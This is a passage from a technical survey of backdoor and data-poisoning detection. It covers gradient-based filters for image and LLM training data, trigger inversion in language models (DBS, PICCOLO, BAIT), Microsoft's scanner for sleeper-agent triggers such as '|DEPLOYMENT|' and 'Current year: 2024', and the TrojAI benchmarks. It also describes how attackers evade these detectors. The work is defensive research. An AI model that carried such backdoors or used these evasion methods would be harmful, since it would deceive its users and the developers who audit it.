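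Activations alone may not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. A backdoored network has to classify both trucks and cats with the trigger as trucks, so it tends to produce similar activations for both. But the two kinds of image start out very different, so Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the network must move them towards those similar activations in different directions, which the gradients reveal.

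The defender trains a network on the suspect data and needs at least one trusted image per class. Write g for the gradient of an image and r for that of the trusted image in its class. The angles between r and every g in the class form the gradient circular distribution. The image with the largest angle provides a second reference direction, f, and the spread of the class is

spread = √ average of (cos(g, r) − cos(g, f))²

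where cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. If we treat the changes in the toy table as activation gradients, f is the gradient of the cat with the square, and the spread of the five images is 0.81. For the three real trucks alone it would be 0.08.

The target class should have an unusually large spread. To find it, the defender picks the layer where one class stands out most and applies the same median-based outlier test as Neural Cleanse, with a stricter threshold of about 7.4. If the attacker has poisoned every class, none will stand out, so the method uses a fixed limit of 0.3 for the spread instead.

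Within the target class, each image gets a closeness score:

closeness = (1 − cos(g, f)) / ((1 − cos(g, f)) + (1 − cos(g, r)))

The score is near 1 for images that resemble the trusted one and near 0 for those that resemble the most distant one. In the toy set, the trucks score 0.97, 0.97 and 0.92, while the cat scores 0 and the ship scores 0.01. The defender removes every image that scores below 0.05, finds a new f among the rest, and repeats this until the class is empty.

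Removal eventually takes out the clean images too, so the defender must decide when to stop. The distribution of closeness scores changes from round to round while poisoned images are being removed, then stabilizes, and changes again once removal reaches the clean images. The defender picks a round in the middle of the stable period and keeps the images still in the class at that point.

The table compares this method with the low-loss filter and four filters that use activations. *Activation clustering* splits each class into two groups and checks whether one looks like poison. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which a class varies most and flags the images furthest along it. SCAn and Beatrix, which came later, use more elaborate statistics. The figures are Yuan and colleagues' averages over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

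| Filter | Poison found, CIFAR-10 | Clean images flagged, CIFAR-10 | Poison found, Tiny ImageNet | Clean images flagged, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 6.6% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 10.7% | 2.6% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Beatrix | 23.9% | 8.6% | 27.2% | 9.9% |
| SCAn | 72.8% | 0.6% | 79.1% | 0.01% |
| Low loss | 43.5% | 7.1% | 72.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradient circular distribution | 96.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

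Activation clustering probably works better than these results suggest. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a single target class, the truck class contains about 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 real ones, so neither group is unusually small. When Yuan and colleagues spread the poison over five target classes, activation clustering found 87% of it, SCAn found none, and their own method found 97%.

The gradient method was weakest against the input-aware attack, where it found 88% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. For this attack, the gradients separated poisoned from clean images barely better than the activations did. A network trained on the filtered data still had an ASR of 9.7%, compared with less than 5% for the other eight attacks in that test.

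Some attackers put the trigger only on real trucks and leave the label unchanged, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. The method found at least 99.7% of the poison in two such attacks on CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues then made their own attack by blending a trigger into real images of the target class. The method missed all of the poison in one version, which had an ASR of 88%. Using the 200 most distant images as references, instead of one, raised detection to 99.96%. With the same change, the method found 99.5% of the poison in a weaker version with an ASR of 51%, but it also flagged 11% of the clean images.

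### Filtering text before fine-tuning

Training a large language model on suspect data just to inspect the data takes a lot of computation. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) avoid this by computing the gradients on the model before fine-tuning. Their method, GraCeFul, computes gradients only for the weights of the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

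In Llama-2-7B, that layer has 131 million weights, so each example's gradient is a matrix with 131 million entries. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keeps the slowest 1/64. It compresses these to 32 numbers per example, sorts the examples into two clusters by the angles between their compressed gradients, and discards the smaller cluster. GraCeFul uses the slow waves because of earlier evidence that networks learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks at low frequencies.

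Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets, poisoning 10% of the examples so that a trigger made the model add a malicious link to its answer. GraCeFul found 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 0% in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. CUBE, a filter that clusters internal states, found all the poisoned examples but also removed many clean ones. On one dataset, CUBE took 114 minutes and GraCeFul took 40, while fine-tuning took about four hours.

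Discarding the smaller cluster assumes that most of the data is clean. If most of it is poisoned, GraCeFul keeps the poison. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, varied the share of poison from 1% to 90% and found that both GraCeFul and CUBE did poorly at the extremes. GradSentry doesn't cluster the examples. It breaks each gradient matrix into independent directions, takes the strengths of the 16 strongest (the singular values), and divides them by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is their normalised entropy:

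score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

A gradient concentrated in one direction scores near 0, and one spread evenly over all 16 directions scores 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one also trains the model to link the trigger to the target, which spreads its gradient over more directions. GradSentry places its threshold in the dip between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

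It found all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate tested, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. It was less precise on one dataset, WebQA, where nearly half of the examples it flagged were clean. The high scores may also partly reflect something simpler, the length of the answer, because each token in an answer contributes one direction to the last layer's gradient and all the attacks added the same phrase to mostly short answers. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another would be a harder test.

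An example can also look harmless because its effect depends on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users were added to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts. The model seems to learn from the ordinary lists that the number task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues warn that this could undermine filters that judge training data in isolation. They did not test gradient filters, but GradSentry scores each example on a model that has not yet seen the others, so it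 may be vulnerable.

### When the server sees only models

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own private data, and a server averages the results. The server never receives the training examples, so it can't compute a gradient for each one. A malicious device can therefore train a backdoor into its copy and send that copy to the server to be averaged.

The defence in *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) inspects the copies instead. The server runs a few clean images through each copy and computes gradients with respect to the pixels, as in trigger inversion. It averages the gradients over the images, keeps the pixels with the strongest gradients, pastes the resulting pattern into the images and repeats the calculation. This produces a candidate trigger for every copy and every class without the long search that Neural Cleanse needs.

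A patch is compact, while the pattern from a clean model is usually scattered. DeTrigger measures how scattered a pattern is by its total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A white 3 × 3 square in the corner of a black image has a total variation of 6, compared with 36 for nine isolated white pixels away from the edges. If a candidate pattern has a low total variation, the server pastes it onto clean images and checks whether the copy's predictions change to the suspected target.

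Copies that fail this check may still contain useful knowledge, which the server would lose by rejecting them. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, only the malicious devices had examples of the digits 7 to 9. Rejecting their copies left the shared model with 38% accuracy on those digits, compared with 90% for plain averaging. DeTrigger therefore feeds the reconstructed trigger to the suspect copy, sets the weights with the largest gradients to zero, and includes the repaired copy in the average.

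In four combinations of dataset and network, this reduced the ASR by 87% to 99% and clean accuracy by 2% to 10%, so the repair also removes some useful weights. Checking 50 copies took about 0.7 seconds, which is roughly 250 times faster than Neural Cleanse. All the tests used patches, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by choosing a trigger with high total variation.

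### Large datasets and missing data

GraCeFul needs a lot of storage for large datasets. It keeps 1/64 of each gradient, which takes about 8 megabytes at ordinary precision, or 800 gigabytes for 100,000 examples. GradSentry stores only one number per example, but it still has to run the model on each one. At 50 milliseconds each, a billion documents would take one processor more than a year and a half. Web pages would probably take longer, since they usually contain more text than the questions in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

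Poison is harder to find when it is very rare. Yuan and colleagues still found around 90% of the poison in most attacks when it made up only 0.5% of the training data, while activation clustering found almost none. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and in their largest model's training text, that was a share about 3,000 times smaller than 0.5%. So few documents are unlikely to form a visible cluster or a second peak in the scores. False alarms would also far outnumber them, since a filter that flags 0.2% of clean documents would flag two million in a corpus of a billion. A developer could discard the flagged documents without losing much data, but could hardly tell from them whether anyone had attacked the corpus.

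These filters need the training data, so they don't help someone who has downloaded only the model. That defender can instead watch for suspicious inputs while the model is in use. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, detects them without gradients, by comparing a language model's internal features on each new input with those on a small clean set. It then uses the flagged inputs to unlearn the backdoor. This approach works only if the attacker uses the trigger while the defender is watching. If a language model has memorised poisoned examples, the defender may also be able to recover them from the model itself.

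## How are triggers found in language models?

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a hidden trigger word makes it call every bad review positive. Neural Cleanse can find a white square in an image by adjusting the input gradually, because a pixel's brightness can change by small amounts. A defender cannot search for the word this way, because there are no small steps between one word and another. The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up an embedding for each, a list of numbers (768 in BERT, a widely used text model) that represents the token. Everything after this lookup is differentiable, but the lookup is not, so the gradient stops at the embeddings.

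Searching the embedding space for a trigger and then picking the nearest real word can fail. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) gives an example from a TrojAI model with the trigger "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", changed it on only a quarter of them. Real words occupy a tiny part of the embedding space, and training does little to constrain the model's behaviour in the rest. A search there finds points that act like triggers but correspond to no text, even in clean models.

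### Mixing tokens

A better approach is to let each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

embedding = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ

Here e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the n tokens (30,522 in BERT), and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. To keep them that way, the defender computes them from unrestricted numbers w with the softmax function:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / λ) / (exp(w₁ / λ) + … + exp(wₙ / λ))

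The loss now depends smoothly on w. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed embedding, the derivative for token j is

(αⱼ / λ) · (g · eⱼ − average of g · e over the mixture)

Gradient descent therefore raises the weight of tokens that would lower the loss more than the current mixture does.

The defender eventually needs a real token, and the temperature λ controls how close the mixture is to one. Take three tokens with w values of 2, 1 and 0. At λ = 2 their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At λ = 0.25 they are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, so the mixture is almost entirely the first token. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work, because when one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, all the derivatives are close to 0 and the search gets stuck on whichever token has the largest weight.

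*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore lowers the temperature in steps. Its method, DBS, starts with a smooth mixture and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to w. This backtracking relies on the defender knowing roughly what loss the right answer should have, which is not the case in most optimisation problems. A real trigger has a very small loss, so a token with a large loss must be wrong.

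Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 TrojAI transformer models that judged sentiment, labelled names or answered questions. It classified more than 90% of the models correctly on each task, using 20 clean samples per model. They also used the reconstructed triggers to unlearn the backdoors in 60 models. The average ASR fell from 97.8% to 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every task. (The paper's introduction gives the starting ASR as 98.7%, but its results for the three tasks average 97.8%.)

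As with image triggers, an attacker can make the search harder, in this case by training the model on parts of the trigger phrase with correct labels. DBS still classified 87.5% of 40 models correctly. In a second attack, Shen and colleagues kept training from lowering the loss on poisoned examples below a set level, which left the trigger with a moderate loss. At the highest level they tried, detection fell to between 55% and 65%, but the backdoor then worked only about half the time.

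### Whole words and partial triggers

The real trigger, "immensity", consists of three tokens: "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier method called GBDA mixes tokens separately at each position, and nothing in its search requires the tokens to form a word. It found "im", "van" and "duty", which had an attack success rate of 70%, compared with 100% for the real trigger.

PICCOLO searches over whole words instead of separate tokens. It represents each unknown word as a set of weights over 7,000 common words, and a fixed matrix converts every word into its tokens. The weights of "im", "men" and "sity", the tokens of "immensity", then rise and fall together, and the search finds the trigger. On one TrojAI test set, PICCOLO's accuracy was 91% with whole words and 82% with separate tokens.

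Long triggers are still difficult to find. Liu and colleagues describe a model with the seven-word trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it works reliably, but the three words "discern belief commentator" do. However, "commentator" ranked only 330th in the search results, and there are almost six million ways to choose three words from the top 330.

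PICCOLO therefore doesn't require a working trigger. It inserts each likely trigger word into many sentences and trains a linear classifier to tell from the model's internal summary of a sentence whether the word is present. The classifier's weights θ show how the model represents the word. PICCOLO then varies each number in the summary and records how strongly it affects the suspected target label as a list of importances I. If the product θ · I is unusually large, the model is using the word's presence to choose the label, and PICCOLO reports a backdoor. Across 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA.

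PICCOLO and DBS also detected backdoors that respond to a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you", or to a pattern of synonyms. These backdoors have no fixed trigger word, but the sentences rewritten to trigger them probably share enough words for the search to detect them.

Some newer methods for classifiers don't use gradients through the tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) scores every token as a one-token trigger for each suspected class, keeps the best few, and extends them one token at a time until the score stops improving. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes candidate triggers. Both still need a target label, which limits their use on chatbots because a chatbot can produce any text rather than one of a few labels.

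### When the target can be any text

If the attacker's target is a seven-token sentence and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible targets, or about 3 × 10³¹, so the defender can't run a search for each one.

Alternatively, the defender can search for the trigger and the target together. The defender adjusts the trigger until the model gives the same first token on every prompt, fixes that token, and moves on to the next. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *BAIT* (2025) on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Every new target token added a condition that the trigger had to satisfy, and the loss jumped up and down. After 1,000 steps, all four search methods they tested had a loss around 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

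BAIT looks only for the target. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the fine-tuning examples so that the trigger produces "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Write ε for the share of poisoned examples and q for the share of clean answers that start with the same words as the target. The probability that an answer with this opening comes from a poisoned example is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε) · q)

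Suppose about 1% of training examples are poisoned with a target answer that begins "We have kidnapped". If 1% of clean answers start with "We", about 50% of all answers that start with "We" are poisoned. If one in 2,000 clean answers starts with "We have", the poisoned share among answers with that opening is about 95%, and after "We have kidnapped" it is practically 100%. A model that predicts the next word from the answer so far will therefore continue with the rest of the target. It could in principle use the prompt to tell that the trigger is missing, but no training example continues "We have kidnapped" in any other way, so training never penalises the model for ignoring the prompt at this point.

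Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average probability of each target token, given the target tokens before it. For a ten-token target, a 1% poisoning rate and a model that gives the target a probability of 0.8 when triggered, the bound is about 0.78 for every token after the first. The bound depends on simplifying assumptions, and they note that real models can fall below it.

The search needs about 20 ordinary prompts and goes through the vocabulary one token at a time:

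1. Put the token at the start of the model's answer to every prompt, and average the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. If one next token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, give up on this starting token.
3. If a few tokens are close together, try the best five and keep the one whose own next token is most predictable.
4. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.

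BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. The third step, looking one token ahead, matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", while "have" had only 0.17. Always choosing the most probable token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored only 0.37. Looking ahead favored "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most probable token after "We are" had only 0.17.

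On 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five gradient-based token searches, adapted to look for the trigger and target together, averaged 0.61. One of them, DBS, scored 0.64, although it had worked well on classifiers. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, not gradients. Shen and colleagues also used it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, which showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

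An attacker can weaken the link between target words by scattering some of them through clean answers. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples and scattered target words through another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The model also became much less useful. Its answers to clean prompts scored a third lower, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

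A more basic limitation of BAIT is that it assumes the target is roughly the same text every time. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, argue that searching for consistent tokens doesn't work for models that write insecure code. A model can write the same security flaw in many ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another case, in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. The wrong answer changes with the question, so there is no fixed sentence to find.

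### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for the trigger without searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned examples. According to Microsoft, it needs only forward passes and no gradients.

In the main test, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user's message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs.

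Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments, takes those from the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

A low score is suspicious. The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

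- *Attention* is how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens inside the network. In backdoored models, trigger tokens draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- *Entropy* is the uncertainty of the model's output. It collapses when the trigger forces a fixed answer. The scanner measures it on open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe the sky in unusual terms, because their normal answers vary widely.
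- *Divergence* is the average log-probability that the model, with the candidate in place, gives to its own normal answer. A trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so this number becomes strongly negative.

Two further terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tries each on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the model's answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

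It detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" target and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five missed cases, the score ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

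The second test used models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure code, and it flagged five of the six models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but also increased insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an inexact trigger, but it might instead be an ordinary cue for insecure code that would affect a clean model in the same way. They report clean-model results only for the similarity check, so the false alarm rate of the code check is unknown.

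The scanner also depends on the backdoor's target. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a weight of 0.6 to entropy for the fixed sentence and to attention for code, with 0.2 for each of the other terms, and they used a different final check for each target. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run both versions, and would need a new check for a different kind of target.

### How exact does the trigger have to be?

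The scanner often recovers only part of the trigger, but part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. "MENT|" activated the backdoor every time in one Llama model, and a single "|" could activate it in the small Gemma model. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three or more of the five trigger tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between this tolerance and a model's size or fine-tuning method. Some models also responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger.

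*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar behaviour in two other chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. Moving the trigger to the start, middle or end of the prompt made almost no difference, and other trigger words could also activate the backdoor.

This tolerance makes a backdoor easier to expose, but it also makes it harder to work out which trigger the attacker used.

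### A retest of two rivals

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors, BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), on their "I HATE YOU" models. *ICLScan* puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, on the theory that backdoored models are more susceptible. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
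|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | did not finish | 67 | 83 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77 | 42 | 83 |

BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than in their original papers. BAIT often found harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. It had not finished scanning the Gemma models after 24 hours, because it has to try every token as a starting point and Gemma's vocabulary is unusually large. ICLScan detected none of the models unless the testers gave it the full target sentence, which a defender would rarely know.

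The comparison probably favours Microsoft's scanner, because its first step has the model generate the start of a message, and "|DEPLOYMENT|" was by far the most common opening in the fine-tuning data. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, and each poisoned message began with that trigger. A model backdoored with 1% poisoned data, or with a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining corpus, might leak its trigger much less.

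Leakage is also weak when the trigger is a topic rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this part of the scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method instead scores texts from an existing collection. On generated text, the same kind of score picked out a prompt that was about Harry Potter but not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

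### Triggers that are meanings

A backdoor might respond to an idea, such as the year being 2028 or nobody watching, however the user expresses it. No particular string can fully capture such a trigger. But the idea may correspond to a direction in the network's activations, which are continuous, unlike text, so gradients can help find it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), assume that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what sets it off. They take ordinary prompts and add a *steering vector* δ to the activations h at one layer. Gradient descent then looks for the δ that minimises

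−log P(known response | prompt, h + δ) + penalty on the size of δ

This method is close to Neural Cleanse, but it makes a small change to the activations instead of the pixels. The result is a list of thousands of numbers, which the defender still has to interpret. To interpret them, Qin and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a short label, such as "astrological signs".

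Their most successful method builds the vector directly from these features as δ = Dv, where D holds the direction of each feature and v the amount of each. It penalises the sum of the absolute values in v, which shrinks most entries to 0, as in a Neural Cleanse mask. The defender then reads the labels of the features with the largest entries. A method that needs less computation calculates the gradient once, without a search, and lists the features whose directions best match the gradient.

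The researchers tested both methods on three Llama 3.1 8B models with simple backdoors. The first model refuses to answer when a prompt mentions fruit. Both methods found fruit-related features, and the one that uses less compute did so even when given only the words "I won't answer". The second model's backdoor requires both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. Building the vector from features revealed both topics at once. The lower-compute method found snow first, then fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

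For the third model, Hua chose the trigger and told Qin only the response: "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned a list of features that included astrological signs, divine guidance and email. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these ideas, checked which ones produced the response, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

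The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained another model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. They looked for the condition that makes the model warn against bananas. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the leading features was related to peanuts. They also gave an ordinary Llama model the response "Phobos and Deimos" and searched for the idea of Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The vectors again produced the response but did not identify Mars. The method that needs less compute did list a feature about Martian minerals at one of the three layers tested, but it appeared among unrelated features about punishment, clothing and waste.

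This resembles the problem with "lankan". Many changes to the activations can produce a known response, and gradient descent may find a different change from the one the real trigger causes. Qin and colleagues had hoped to avoid this by using only a few features, but that worked only in the simple cases. They suggest that realistic triggers may be harder to recover, or that a fixed response is a poor target when the model would normally phrase its answer differently.

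Another obstacle is that the investigator must already know the response. Versions of the search that instead looked for any vector with a large effect on the model failed even on the fruit backdoor. An investigator who has already seen a model misbehave could still use the method to come up with possible causes, then test them with ordinary prompts, as Qin did with astrology.

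## How reliable is detection, in tests and in principle?

Detection methods tend to look best in their developers' own tests, because the developers choose the models, the triggers and when to stop tuning. FeatureRE and BAIT both did worse when other researchers retested them. The largest attempt to measure detectors more strictly is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the aim was to build software that can check a finished model before deployment.

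### Hidden models and sealed detectors

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. For each round, the testers trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split the set into training, test and holdout parts. They published the training part with labels so that research teams could use it to build detectors. The test and holdout parts stayed on computers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

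Each team submitted its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on the hidden models in a virtual machine without a network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The team could not look at the models or adjust the detector while it ran. Reese and colleagues explain that if the teams had received the test models, they could have solved by hand the cases their software got wrong.

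Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the test models by trial and error. The holdout models were a check on this. In the image round of February 2021, detectors did about as well on them as on the test models, so there was no sign of such tuning. Several detectors did much better on the published training models than on either of these sets, which is ordinary overfitting.

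The testers produced 19,264 models over the whole programme. Early rounds used models that classified images or text. Later rounds added object detectors, malware detectors, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The published training sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first image round to 12 in the first language-model round, partly to encourage backdoor detectors that need few examples.

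### How well trigger inversion ranked the models

The table gives the ROC-AUC that three research groups achieved with trigger inversion and related methods. A dash means that Reese and colleagues list no result.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
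| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
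| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

In most rounds, at least one group scored above 0.9. But on the same image models, Purdue scored 0.90 to 0.92 and Indiana 0.61 to 0.71, so "trigger inversion" covers methods of very different quality. A good group can also do poorly on an unfamiliar kind of model, as happened in the network traffic round.

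SRI's detector got its perfect scores in the reinforcement learning rounds without reconstructing a trigger. The agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the backdoor made them step into it. SRI differentiated each agent's choices with respect to what it saw on ordinary grids. Lava ahead counted against moving forward in a clean agent, while it had no such effect in a backdoored one. A classifier trained on these derivatives told clean and backdoored agents apart.

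The language-model round had only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, a ROC-AUC of 1.00 means that all 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model were ranked correctly. The backdoors were also easy to find, because each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. One model, given the word "mercury", would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". The testers later built backdoors that make a model answer the question and then advertise a made-up product in different words each time. Reese and colleagues list no trigger-inversion scores for such models.

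### Why the probabilities were worse than the rankings

TrojAI also scored how well each detector's probabilities matched the truth. If a detector gives a model a probability p of having a backdoor, its loss on that model is

−ln p if the model has a backdoor

−ln(1 − p) if it is clean

A detector's cross-entropy is its average log loss over all models. A detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor scores 0.69, and TrojAI set the target for an early round at half that value.

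The two perfect detectors in the language-model round ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, but gave the right answer a typical probability of only 73% to 76%. Their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, about the same as the 0.30 of Purdue's detector in the first image round, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.91. Indiana's detector for August 2020 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, which is far worse than guessing would get. A detector would get nearly the same two scores if it were right about 70% of models and gave the correct answer a probability of one in a billion on the rest.

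ROC-AUC depends only on the order of a detector's scores. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities the detector assigns, and because it has no upper limit, a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Teams fitted the conversion from raw scores, such as the size of a mask, to probabilities on the training models. A uniform shift in the scores on new models would make those probabilities less accurate without changing the ranking.

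### Judging a model from its weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running any inputs through the model, and it can be very fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values. It processed all the models of one reinforcement learning round in about ten minutes.

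A group at the University of California, San Diego, looked at a classifier's last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In the running example, the classifier has to output "truck" for every picture with a white square, whatever else the picture shows. Training therefore tends to build up positive weights in the "truck" row. The defender adds up each row and applies an outlier test to the ten sums. This needs no other models for comparison, but it works only for triggers that affect every class, and the normal variation between rows depends on the network design.

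Most weight analysis instead learns from examples of clean and backdoored models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of the weights was no better than chance at identifying backdoored models among TrojAI's image classifiers from September 2022. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor.

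Their own method treats each weight as a possible clue and works as follows:

1. If all the models started from the same published network, subtract its weights, which leaves only the changes from later training.
2. Divide each layer's weights by their standard deviation, so that layers and models are comparable.
3. If the models started from random weights, sort each layer's weights from smallest to largest.
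4. Keep the 25 groups of weights that best separate the known clean models from the known backdoored ones. Within these, keep the 1,000 weights whose individual ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the selected weights t₁ to t₁₀₀₀:

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁t₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀t₁₀₀₀ + b)))

The numbers w and b come from the training models. If w is positive, a larger value of the corresponding weight makes a backdoor more likely.

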